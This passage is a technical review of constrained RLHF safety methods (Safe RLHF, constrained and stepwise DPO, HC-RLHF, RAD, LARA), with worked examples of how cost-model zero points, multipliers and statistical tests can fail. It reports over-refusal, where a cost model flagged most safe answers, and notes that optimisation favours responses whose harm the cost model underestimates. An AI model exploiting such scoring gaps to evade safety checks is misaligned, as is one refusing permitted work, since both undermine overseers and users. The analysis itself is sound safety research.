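Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%), though the safety judgments were still noisy.

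### How the labels fix the zero

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model C gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. For a pair in which annotators judged y⁺ more harmful than y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(C(y⁺) − C(y⁻)) − [log σ(s⁺C(y⁺)) + log σ(s⁻C(y⁻))],

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The term before the brackets comes from the comparison and depends only on the difference in cost. The bracketed term comes from the labels and depends on each cost separately. Dai and colleagues interpret it as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is exactly 0, the same device that Cosner and colleagues use for robots.

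Suppose annotators labelled response A unsafe and response B safe, and judged A more harmful.

| Costs of A and B | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 0 and −2 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

With the comparison alone, every row would have the same loss. When the labels are included, shifting both costs up or down from 1 and −1 by the same amount raises the loss.

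If the labels follow the model, an annotator labels a response with cost c unsafe with probability σ(c), so a cost of 0 means a 50% chance of being labelled unsafe. The zero point reflects the annotators' judgment, so it doesn't account for harms they overlook.

### The constraint and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues began with a strict constraint, under which every response to every prompt must have a cost of at most 0. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an average. The language model has to maximise its expected reward subject to

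expected cost ≤ −d.

Training ran in three rounds, with limits on the average cost of 0, −3 and −3. A response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being labelled unsafe. However, an average cost of −3 does not keep the share of unsafe responses near 5%, because very low costs on some responses can offset high costs on others.

Training alternates between the language model and the Lagrange multiplier λ:

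1. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the two scoring models score them.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ). A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence discourages it from drifting far from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before the round.
3. The multiplier changes according to ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ × (recent average cost + d), where α is a step size.

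With α = 0.04, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises the multiplier λ from 1 to 1.08. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with λ. Reward and cost have equal weight when λ = 1, and cost has three quarters of the weight when λ = 3.

### One prompt and two responses

An example shows how much depends on where zero falls on the cost scale. Response A is a detailed, harmful answer with reward 1 and cost 1. Response B is a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1. The reference policy produces each with probability ½, the KL penalty has weight 1, and the average cost must be at most 0.

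For a fixed λ, the best policy has a known form, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive for this problem. Each response's probability is proportional to

reference probability × e^((reward − λ × cost) / KL weight).

The odds of A over B are therefore e^(1 − λ) / e^λ = e^(1 − 2λ). If p is the probability of A, the average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the constraint requires p ≤ ½. With λ = 0, p would be 0.73 and the average cost 0.46, which is too high. The multiplier has to rise until the odds are even, which requires 1 − 2λ = 0, or λ = 0.5.

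Lowering both costs by 1, to 0 and −2, makes the average cost −2(1 − p), which can never exceed 0. The constraint then has no effect, so λ = 0 and p stays at 0.73.

If we instead add 1 to both original costs, making them 2 and 0, the average cost is 2p, which exceeds 0 unless the model never gives A. So no policy with full support (one that gives every response some chance) meets the constraint. Every finite multiplier λ leaves A some probability, so λ rises for as long as training continues.

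| Costs of A and B | Chance that A is judged more harmful | Multiplier | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 and −2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | rises without limit | falls towards 0 |

The gap in cost is 2 in every row, so the comparisons are identical. A developer who trained the cost model on comparisons alone could get a language model that gives the harmful answer nearly three-quarters of the time, or one that almost always refuses, and could not tell from the data which was right.

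Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, note that defining the requirement relative to the reference policy avoids this problem. In the example, requiring an average cost no higher than the reference's gives p ≤ ½ and λ = 0.5 in all three rows. But the reference may be a poor standard. Annotators judged 53% of the responses from Dai and colleagues' starting model to be harmful.

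### What Safe RLHF achieved

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, which is small by today's standards. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On the Elo scale used in chess, human judges rated the final model 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

This cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also collected new comparisons, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. In a more informative test, which used only the first round's responses, conventional RLHF trained on a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

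Dai and colleagues also tried training on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. This is a little surprising, because in the idealised problem a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier gives the same policy. In the example, a fixed weight of 0.5 would do as well as any adaptive scheme. The adaptive method may have done better because it found a weight between the ones they tried, or because changing the weight during training helps in a way the idealised problem leaves out.

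### When the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit, so it is highest when the cost reaches the limit. It then keeps pushing the cost down, and falls only once the cost is below the limit. Using a moving average of the cost adds further delay. As a result, the model can alternate between being too cautious and too permissive. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes such oscillation, along with weak constraint satisfaction, as a common failing of Lagrangian methods.

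In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. They capped the multiplier λ because plain updates to it could make the model collapse. In the training run they plot, λ quickly rose to the cap and stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer. It then oscillated together with the reward and the cost before declining to zero.

The adaptive multiplier still proved more forgiving than a fixed one. With fixed weights, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With adaptive updates, the final model won about 70% of comparisons with the original on both helpfulness and safety, wherever λ started. (GPT-4o judged these comparisons.)

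A cap can prevent the multiplier λ from reaching the value needed to satisfy the constraint. In the two-response example, a cap of 0.3 would leave p at 0.60 and the average cost at 0.20, above the limit. A cap would also stop λ from rising forever when the zero is misplaced, which protects the training run but hides the fault.

### Training without the reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable, so many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the formula for the best policy. With λ = 0, the formula implies that

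reward gap = KL weight × [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))],

where π is the trained policy and π_ref the reference. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry loss, so it needs no reward model. The prompt's unknown constant cancels in the subtraction. That is convenient for helpfulness, but it means that DPO on harm comparisons learns nothing about the level of harm.

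In constrained DPO, Liu and colleagues keep the reward and cost models but don't use reinforcement learning. For a given λ, they score the existing responses by R − λC, generate new comparisons from those scores, and run DPO on them. They then raise λ if the resulting model's average cost is above the limit, lower it if not, and repeat. They tested the method on 2,000 prompts with five responses each, with a cost limit of 0 and learned reward and cost models for evaluation.

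| | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before DPO | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best choice because it earns the most reward within the limit. But if its costs are roughly normally distributed and the spread is their standard deviation, almost half of its responses have costs above 0, compared with about an eighth for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF also ended far below its limit of 0, which suggests that it gave up more reward than the constraint required. The comparison is imperfect because Safe RLHF started from a different base model.

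Akifumi Wachi and co-authors proposed **stepwise alignment**, also known as SACPO, in 2024. The formula for the best policy splits into two factors, one for reward and one for cost, so a developer can run DPO for helpfulness, then run it again for safety with the helpful model as the new reference. In the example, the helpfulness stage gives odds of e^1 for A, and the safety stage multiplies them by e^(−2λ), which restores even odds if λ = 0.5. However, the developer has to know that value. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, criticise the method's theory for assuming that the best multiplier is known in advance.

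**SafeDPO** (2025) reorders existing comparisons so that a safe response beats an unsafe one, then runs DPO. Like CrashPBO, it turns safety labels into comparisons and never estimates how far a response is from a limit. Wei and colleagues note that methods that reorder the data this way have no theoretical guarantees for the trained model.

**Primal-dual DPO.** Wei and colleagues themselves do without a cost model. They first train a helpful policy π_r with ordinary DPO. They then train the final policy π on the harm comparisons, using

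implied cost of y = (KL weight / λ) × ln(π_r(y)/π(y)),

up to a constant for each prompt. A response is costly to the extent that the final policy gives it less probability than the helpful policy does. In the example, π_r gives A and B probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the final policy gives each 0.5, and λ is 0.5, so the implied gap is 2, as it should be.

The implied costs also have no zero point, so although skipping the cost model saves memory and computation, the method still needs safe-or-unsafe labels to update λ. It collects these labels for responses from the reference policy, converts the share labelled unsafe into a cost, and reweights the responses by how likely the current policy is to give them. In practice, Wei and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,024 labelled examples.

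### A cost model that flags safe answers

A language model learns to refuse harmless requests if its cost model scores harmless answers as unsafe. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. It caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier they trained on safety labels alone, using the same project's training data, flagged 22 of the safe responses and missed 8 of the unsafe ones. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model flagged as unsafe a reply that only advised a novelist to have the character call a locksmith.

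These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. The counts imply an accuracy of 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% for their cost models at the same task. Liu and colleagues measured an average cost well below zero for the first-round Safe RLHF model, but Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model. Different prompts could explain part of the gap. Since nearly all the errors go in one direction, the scores may also have ranked responses reasonably well but with the cut-off in the wrong place, as in the last row of the two-response example.

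Pandit and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function. They argue that K responses to a prompt yield K labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as K grows. In their example, a safe response keeps losing comparisons to an even safer one whose cost is fixed at −0.9. With about five responses to the prompt, the losing response's cost rises above 0.

But the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts both responses' labels again in every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. With that weighting, the response in the example ends up with a cost of −0.45, on the safe side, however many pairs there are. The example also depends on fixing the safer response's cost. If both costs could vary, the model could satisfy every label and every comparison by making both costs strongly negative. An implementation that counted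 each label only once could still have the problem, and Ji and colleagues' version of the loss includes an adjustable weight on the labels.

The trained language model over-refused much less than the cost model's errors would suggest. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts, 250 of which are harmless but contain alarming words. Human reviewers found that the Safe RLHF model responded appropriately to 221 of those 250, and Pandit and colleagues' model to 225. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 18 of the Safe RLHF model's responses to the same 250 prompts.

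### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

expected reward − λ × max{expected cost − limit, 0},

with λ fixed. The penalty is zero when the average cost is within the limit, whereas an ordinary weighted cost goes on rewarding lower costs indefinitely. In the two-response example, any penalty weight of 0.5 or more gives exactly the right policy, with p = ½. An ordinary fixed weight of 30 would reduce the odds of A to e^(−59). The developer therefore only has to choose a large enough λ, without finding the exact value.

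Their theorem is that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value the reward can take. The proof works only if the best permitted policy has a non-negative expected reward, a condition missing from the theorem. If rewards can be negative, the proof works with λ ≥ 2R_max/ε, which is 200 for rewards between −10 and 10 and ε = 0.1.

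In practice they chose λ by trial and error. With λ = 30, every response in their test counted as safe, including those to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, but many responses became much less helpful. The idealised objective would not have this side effect, because its penalty is zero when the average cost is within the limit. The side effect may arise because training estimates the average cost from small batches, so the penalty applies at full strength whenever a batch's estimate happens to exceed the limit.

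To separate the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination and had people judge the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Labels only | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model alone helped more than changing the objective alone, and changing both helped far more than the sum of the separate effects. The prompts came from the collection that Pandit and colleagues assembled to expose the weaknesses of existing cost models, so the test favours their own cost model. The result also conflicts with that of Dai and colleagues, who found that a safety classifier's output worked much worse as a cost than their combined model. The two classifiers had different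 training data, and neither team tested the other's.

In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people judged CS-RLHF more harmless than Safe RLHF 59% of the time and more helpful 54% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Against stepwise alignment, the figures were 52% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness. The harmlessness difference, 554 wins to 509, could easily be due to chance.

The fixed penalty still works only if the zero point of the cost scale is correct. In the two-response example, the penalty never applies if both costs are 1 too low and always applies if both are 1 too high, in which case a λ of 30 nearly eliminates response A.

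### Bounds when both scores are learned

Recent theory asks how errors in the learned scores affect the final policy. Latham and Moharrami study a fixed set of comparisons for reward and for the constrained quantity. Suppose that, with high probability, the learned reward is never off by more than ε₁ and the learned constraint score by more than ε₂. They prove that after T updates of the multiplier,

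violation ≤ ε₂ + (a term of order 1/T)

lost reward ≤ min{2ε₁, ε₁²/(2η)} + Λε₂,

where η is the KL weight and Λ is the largest multiplier that the algorithm allows.

Errors in the constraint score therefore matter more than errors in the reward. If both scores are off by at most 0.1, η = 1 and Λ = 2, the reward model's error contributes 0.005 to the bound on lost reward, and the constraint's error contributes 0.2. Reward errors matter less because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in response to them. Latham and Moharrami also give a cautious version that tightens the limit by ε₂. The policy then satisfies the true constraint whenever the error bounds hold, but the possible loss of reward is somewhat larger.

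These bounds assume that each score is a linear function of known features, that its zero is already calibrated, and that the algorithm can compute exact averages over all responses. As in Deb and colleagues' bounds, ε₂ also depends on the slope of the σ curve at the largest possible gap. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment on Safe RLHF's type of data, the fitted parameters were large enough to allow gaps of about 232, where the slope is below 10^(−100). The general bound then gives no information beyond the scores' allowed range. The experiment reduced the estimated violation from 0.24 to nearly 0, but that estimate came from the learned scores themselves. It also maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, which reverses the usual roles.

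Wei and colleagues prove bounds on how much reward primal-dual DPO loses and how far it violates the cost constraint. The bounds shrink with more rounds, more labels and comparisons that better cover the relevant responses. The terms that depend on the labels include a factor for how much more likely the trained policy is than the reference policy to give some response. With rewards, costs and the paper's bound on the multiplier all set to 1, this factor can reach about 400 when the KL weight is 1, and about 10^26 when it is 0.1. The bounds apply to a random mixture of the policies from every round, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to store all of them and pick one at random for each reply.

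The same paper offers a method that needs neither labels nor the Bradley–Terry model. The method limits the probability that annotators judge the trained model's response more harmful than one from the reference policy. In the two-response example, that probability is 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, whichever of the three sets of costs is true. A limit of 0.5 again gives p ≤ ½.

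## What a guarantee about a learned cost model covers

After training a language model, a developer will want to know whether its responses meet the harm limit. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 offer guarantees for a trained model. Each guarantee covers a slightly different quantity, usually a score from the learned cost model rather than harm itself.

### A safety test on held-out prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Its method, high-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), follows the Seldonian framework, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out for machine learning in general. The user states a condition and a tolerated probability of failure, δ, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data give enough evidence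 that it meets the condition. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this approach is attractive because users can state the constraint directly instead of tuning abstract penalty weights.

HC-RLHF works as follows:

1. **Split the prompts.** One part is for training and the other for the safety test.
2. **Select a candidate.** On the training part, the algorithm maximises reward subject to a pessimistic constraint: average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit. The factor K is deliberately large, because training checks the same data many times and can become overconfident.
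3. **Test the candidate.** The candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. **Return it or refuse.** If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The pessimism in step 2 only makes the candidate more likely to pass. The guarantee comes entirely from the test.

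Suppose costs lie between −1 and 1, the limit is 0, and there are 2,000 held-out responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin to add to the observed average at 95% confidence is

2 × √(ln(20) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.055.

A candidate with an average cost of −0.08 has an upper bound of −0.025 and passes. A candidate with an average of −0.04 has an upper bound of 0.015, so the algorithm refuses to return it, even though it may well be within the limit. In their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t-test, which replaces the full range of costs with their observed spread and usually gives a smaller margin. (Their printed pseudocode forgets to subtract the limit before comparing the bound with zero, which matters whenever the limit is not 0.)

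Under the theorem, the algorithm has probability at most δ of returning a model whose expected learned cost exceeds the limit. With δ = 0.05, this does not mean that 95% of returned models are within the limit. If every candidate is over the limit, the algorithm rejects at least 95% of them, but any it does return are over the limit.

Retrying also weakens the guarantee. A developer who trains 20 bad candidates, each with a fresh test set and a 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% among the 20 attempts fixes this and raises the margin only modestly, from 0.055 to 0.077.

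The theorem defines "no solution found" as safe and does not specify what the developer should deploy instead. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer might revert to a base model, but the test provides no evidence about that model.

### What the theorem assumes

Hoeffding's inequality requires only that costs are bounded. The t-test also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when harm is rare. Suppose one response in 2,000 has a cost of 1 and all the others have a cost of −0.0004. The expected cost is slightly above 0, so the model should fail. But 37% of samples of 2,000 contain no harmful response. In those samples every cost is −0.0004, so the margin is zero and the model passes. The error rate is therefore 37% instead of 5%.

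The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may change, since people can rephrase requests to evade detection and once-rare harmful prompts can become common.

A more basic problem is that the limit is measured from an arbitrary zero. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety-label terms that fix the zero in Safe RLHF. A different zero could therefore change a failing average cost of 0.5 to a passing −0.5. The theorem holds either way because it is about the cost model's output. The test works with any fixed cost model, so a developer could restore the label terms without changing the proof.

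Chittepu and colleagues tried HC-RLHF on three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, using the BeaverTails dataset, which has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. However, the runs resampled the same data, and the final evaluation used the same cost model. Because the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment also does not show whether the test would reject one that exceeded the limit.

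With one Llama run per method at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4o-mini compared the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF models' responses to 100 other prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Four layers of error

A model that passes the test could still be unsafe because of four kinds of error:

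- **Sampling.** The held-out responses may be milder than the model's responses in general.
- **Cost model against human labels.** The cost model may score a response as safe when annotators would call it unsafe.
- **Labels against actual harm.** Annotators may approve a response that later hurts someone, for example because they miss a medical error.
- **Shift.** Training changes the language model's responses, and the cost model may be less accurate on the new ones.

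HC-RLHF's confidence margin covers only sampling error. Suppose the learned costs are on average 0.1 lower than those annotators would assign. A model with an average learned cost of −0.06 has an upper bound of −0.005 and passes the test, but annotators would give it an average cost of 0.04, which is over the limit. Testing on 200,000 responses would shrink the margin to 0.0055 but leave the error of 0.1 unchanged.

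The developer could tighten the limit to −0.1 to compensate, but would first need to know that the error is no larger than that. If people scored the 2,000 held-out responses directly on the same scale, the developer could apply Hoeffding's inequality to their scores, with the same margin of 0.055, and would not need the cost model for the test.

The gap between labels and actual harm is harder to measure, partly because harm depends on context. An answer about drug doses may be suitable for a hospital and dangerous in an app for teenagers. A developer can write a different definition of safety for each, but an automatic judge may not apply it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models as safety judges. The models could learn from new information, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety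 differed from the one they had learned in training.

### Averages that hide rare harm

Even a perfect cost model would not make an average limit protective. Suppose 1% of responses have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −0.02. The average is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−0.02) = −0.0098,

which is below a limit of 0. Over a million conversations, the model would give about 10,000 harmful responses. HC-RLHF's t-test would pass this model about 99% of the time with 2,000 held-out responses, and it would be right to do so, because the expected cost really is within the limit.

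A developer could instead limit the share of harmful responses, so that mild responses cannot offset harmful ones. Verifying that the limit is met takes a lot of data when the permitted share is small. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful, the developer needs about 3,000 test responses, none of them harmful. For one in a million, the number is about 3 million.

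*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on first-order stochastic dominance. The dominance check sorts the responses of the new model and of a reference model by cost, then compares them percentile by percentile. The new model's costs are stochastically smaller if its cost is no higher at any percentile. The model in the example fails this check against a reference whose responses all have a cost of 0, because its worst 1% of responses have a cost above 0.

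Strict dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a weaker condition:

∫ w(q) × max{Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0} dq ≥ κ.

Q(q) is the cost at percentile q, w(q) is the weight on that percentile, and κ is the required improvement. Putting all the weight on the top 10% targets conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst tenth of responses.

This condition includes only the percentiles at which the new model is better. In the example, 99% of responses improve on the reference by 0.02, so with equal weights the condition holds for any κ up to 0.0198. With the CVaR weights, the left-hand side is 0.018, so the condition would hold for a κ of 0.01 even though the average cost of the worst tenth has risen from 0 to 0.082.

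Chittepu and colleagues' own result allows for this. They prove that

risk of new model ≤ risk of reference − κ + reverse gap,

where the reverse gap adds up the percentiles at which the new model is worse. The promised improvement of κ therefore follows only if the reverse gap is zero. They state that it typically approaches zero as training converges, but nothing in the constraint forces it to. Limiting the reverse gap directly would do so.

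RAD compares the new model's cost distribution with a reference's, so adding the same constant to every cost has no effect. Adding a different constant for each prompt can change the comparison, even though comparisons within prompts cannot determine these constants either. Suppose the reference's costs on two prompts are 1 and 0, and the new model's are 0 and 1. The two distributions are identical. If we add 5 to the costs for the second prompt, the reference's costs become 1 and 5 and the new model's become 0 and 6, so the new model's highest cost now exceeds the reference's. The difference in average cost is zero in both cases.

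Chittepu and colleagues trained seven versions of RAD with different weights, using Qwen2.5-3B and BeaverTails. The learned cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for the CVaR version. The CVaR version had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth and a higher cost on average, as expected from its weights.

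In a further test on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and lost on 25%, while the version with equal weights won 38% and lost 40%. Results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so neither difference is convincing.

### Calibrating a frozen model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model's weights unchanged and apply the constraint when it responds. Their method, LARA, has three steps:

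1. The model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For any multiplier λ, a program reweights these responses using the formula for the best policy and estimates the resulting average cost. This cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ at which it meets the limit.
3. In use, the model writes 20 candidates for each prompt and returns the one with the highest R − λC. This is best-of-N sampling, with N = 20.

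The paper's theorem bounds the error in λ, not the cost of the responses users see. It also needs far more data than was available. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, a KL weight of 1 and a search for λ between 0 and 1, the theorem applies only with at least 9.5 million responses per prompt.

Chittepu and colleagues say that for best-of-N sampling, the calibrated λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem. This claim is too strong, because the formula spreads probability over all responses, while best-of-N always picks the one with the top score. In the earlier example with two responses, the right λ was 0.5. With λ = 0.49, the formula gives the harmful response a probability of 0.505, so the average cost is 0.01. Best-of-20 returns the harmful response almost every time, so its average cost is close to 1.

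The effect is weaker on real prompts, which have many possible responses with different scores. For Llama 3.2-3B with limits between −3.5 and −4.5, the average learned cost ended between 0.02 and 0.14 below the limit. The multiplier rose from 0.6 at a limit of −4 to 17.4 at −4.5, and no multiplier could bring the average cost down to −5. The paper describes the calibrated λ as a heuristic for the other decoding methods tested, which steer the model word by word.

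The cost limit was −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, because the Llama model already had a low average cost before any calibration. The cost model again learned from comparisons alone, so each limit sets how much to improve on that model's starting point rather than a common standard of harm.

### What "certifiable" means in Certifiable Safe RLHF

The main theorem of Pandit and colleagues bounds the expected learned cost of the exact best policy under their fixed penalty. They state that it does not bound the cost of each response. Training only approximates the best policy, and the method does not test how good the approximation is. The method therefore produces no safety certificate in the sense of a bound computed from data. A developer could obtain one by applying HC-RLHF's held-out test to the trained model.

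An appendix does give a guarantee for individual responses. The model writes N candidates, and a program returns the one with the highest value of

reward − λ × max{cost − limit, 0}.

If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the learned cost of the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. As with the main theorem, the proof also requires a non-negative reward, here for the candidate within the limit. Discarding every candidate above the limit would give a stronger guarantee, since the learned cost would not exceed the limit at all, and there would be no λ to choose.

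The condition that at least one candidate is within the limit matters most for prompts designed to defeat safeguards. If each candidate independently has a 90% chance of exceeding the limit, all ten exceed it about 35% of the time, and the program returns one of them anyway, although refusing would be safer. Pandit and colleagues report that, with ten candidates, over 90% of their model's responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

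### Bringing human labels into the test

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, extend the statistical guarantee to the gap between automatic scores and human labels. People label a small set of responses. An automatic judge, which could be a cost model with a cut-off, labels the same set and a much larger one. The small set gives estimates of how often the judge flags unsafe responses (its true positive rate, TPR) and safe ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If a share r of all responses is unsafe, the judge should flag a share of

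FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r.

Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 10% of responses are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones. If exactly 10% of responses were unsafe, the judge would flag 13.5% of them all. With 10,000 judge labels and 500 human labels, 50 of them "unsafe", the method lowers the threshold from 13.5% to 11.7% to allow for uncertainty at the 95% level. To meet the lower threshold, a model would need a true unsafe rate of about 7.9%.

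An ordinary test on the 500 human labels alone would require a true rate of about 7.8%, so in this case the judge's 10,000 labels add almost nothing. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of 9.3% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those error rates the "Oracle Gap" and prove that the judge improves on human labels alone only if it is accurate enough. They confirmed the theory on several datasets, including Safe RLHF's.

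*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of label to estimate the failure rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the judge pass uncertain cases to people and uses human labels to bound the judge's error rate on the rest.

The table shows which layers of error each guarantee covers.

| Guarantee | Sampling | Cost model against labels | Labels against harm | Shift in responses |
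|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAD | No | No | No | No |
| LARA | For the multiplier only | No | No | No |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | No | No | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues' test | Yes | Yes | No | If people label the final model's responses |

HC-RLHF scores the final model's own responses, so its test would detect a rise in their learned cost but not a loss of accuracy in the cost model.

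### How optimisation widens the gap

Training or selecting responses for low learned cost favours those whose harm the cost model underestimates. Suppose 20 responses are equally harmful, and the cost model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The response with the lowest score will appear about 0.19 less harmful than it is. This error is more than three times the sampling margin of 0.055, even though the cost model was unbiased before selection. Pandit and colleagues note that, with their own selection rule, drawing more candidates may stop leading towards the best response if the scores contain errors.

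They also report human reviews of responses that their cost model accepted as safe. Reviewers judged 56 of 898 such responses from their trained model unsafe (6.2%), compared with 72 of 786 (9.2%) from the Safe RLHF model. The cost model's approvals were therefore no less reliable for the model trained against it. But that model's responses were safer overall, which by itself lowers the share judged unsafe, so the comparison cannot show whether training made the cost model less accurate.

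The experiments on HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA used learned models and GPT judges, with no human reviewers. In the LARA experiments on Llama, a separate learned cost model rated the responses as highly harmful with λ = 0 and much less so with the calibrated λ, while GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues recommend trusting the learned models. They argue that the GPT judge conflates helpfulness with harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. They may be right, but the same pattern could arise if the selection mainly improved features that affect only the learned cost models' ratings. Human labels would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

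Evidence from other safety judges gives reason for caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels and found that many performed close to chance when the prompts and models differed from those used in validation.

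## When people's answers do not fit the preference model

Safety certificates built from comparisons usually assume that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But patients get tired, disagree with one another and change during treatment, so a certificate can be wrong even if every calculation behind it is correct. More answers may only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

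### Careless answers

Suppose a patient stops paying attention in 10% of duels and names either setting with equal probability. The better setting's win rate is then

0.05 + 0.9 × σ(true gap),

which never exceeds 0.95. A program that does not allow for carelessness interprets a win rate of 0.95 as a gap of 2.94, so that is the largest gap it can ever infer, apart from chance.

| True gap | Win rate, careful answers | Win rate, 10% coin flips | Gap the program infers |
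|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 2.94 |

A setting 5 units below the old one appears to be only 2.8 units below it. If the clinician accepts any setting that appears to be up to 3 units below the old one, every setting passes, no matter how painful it is.

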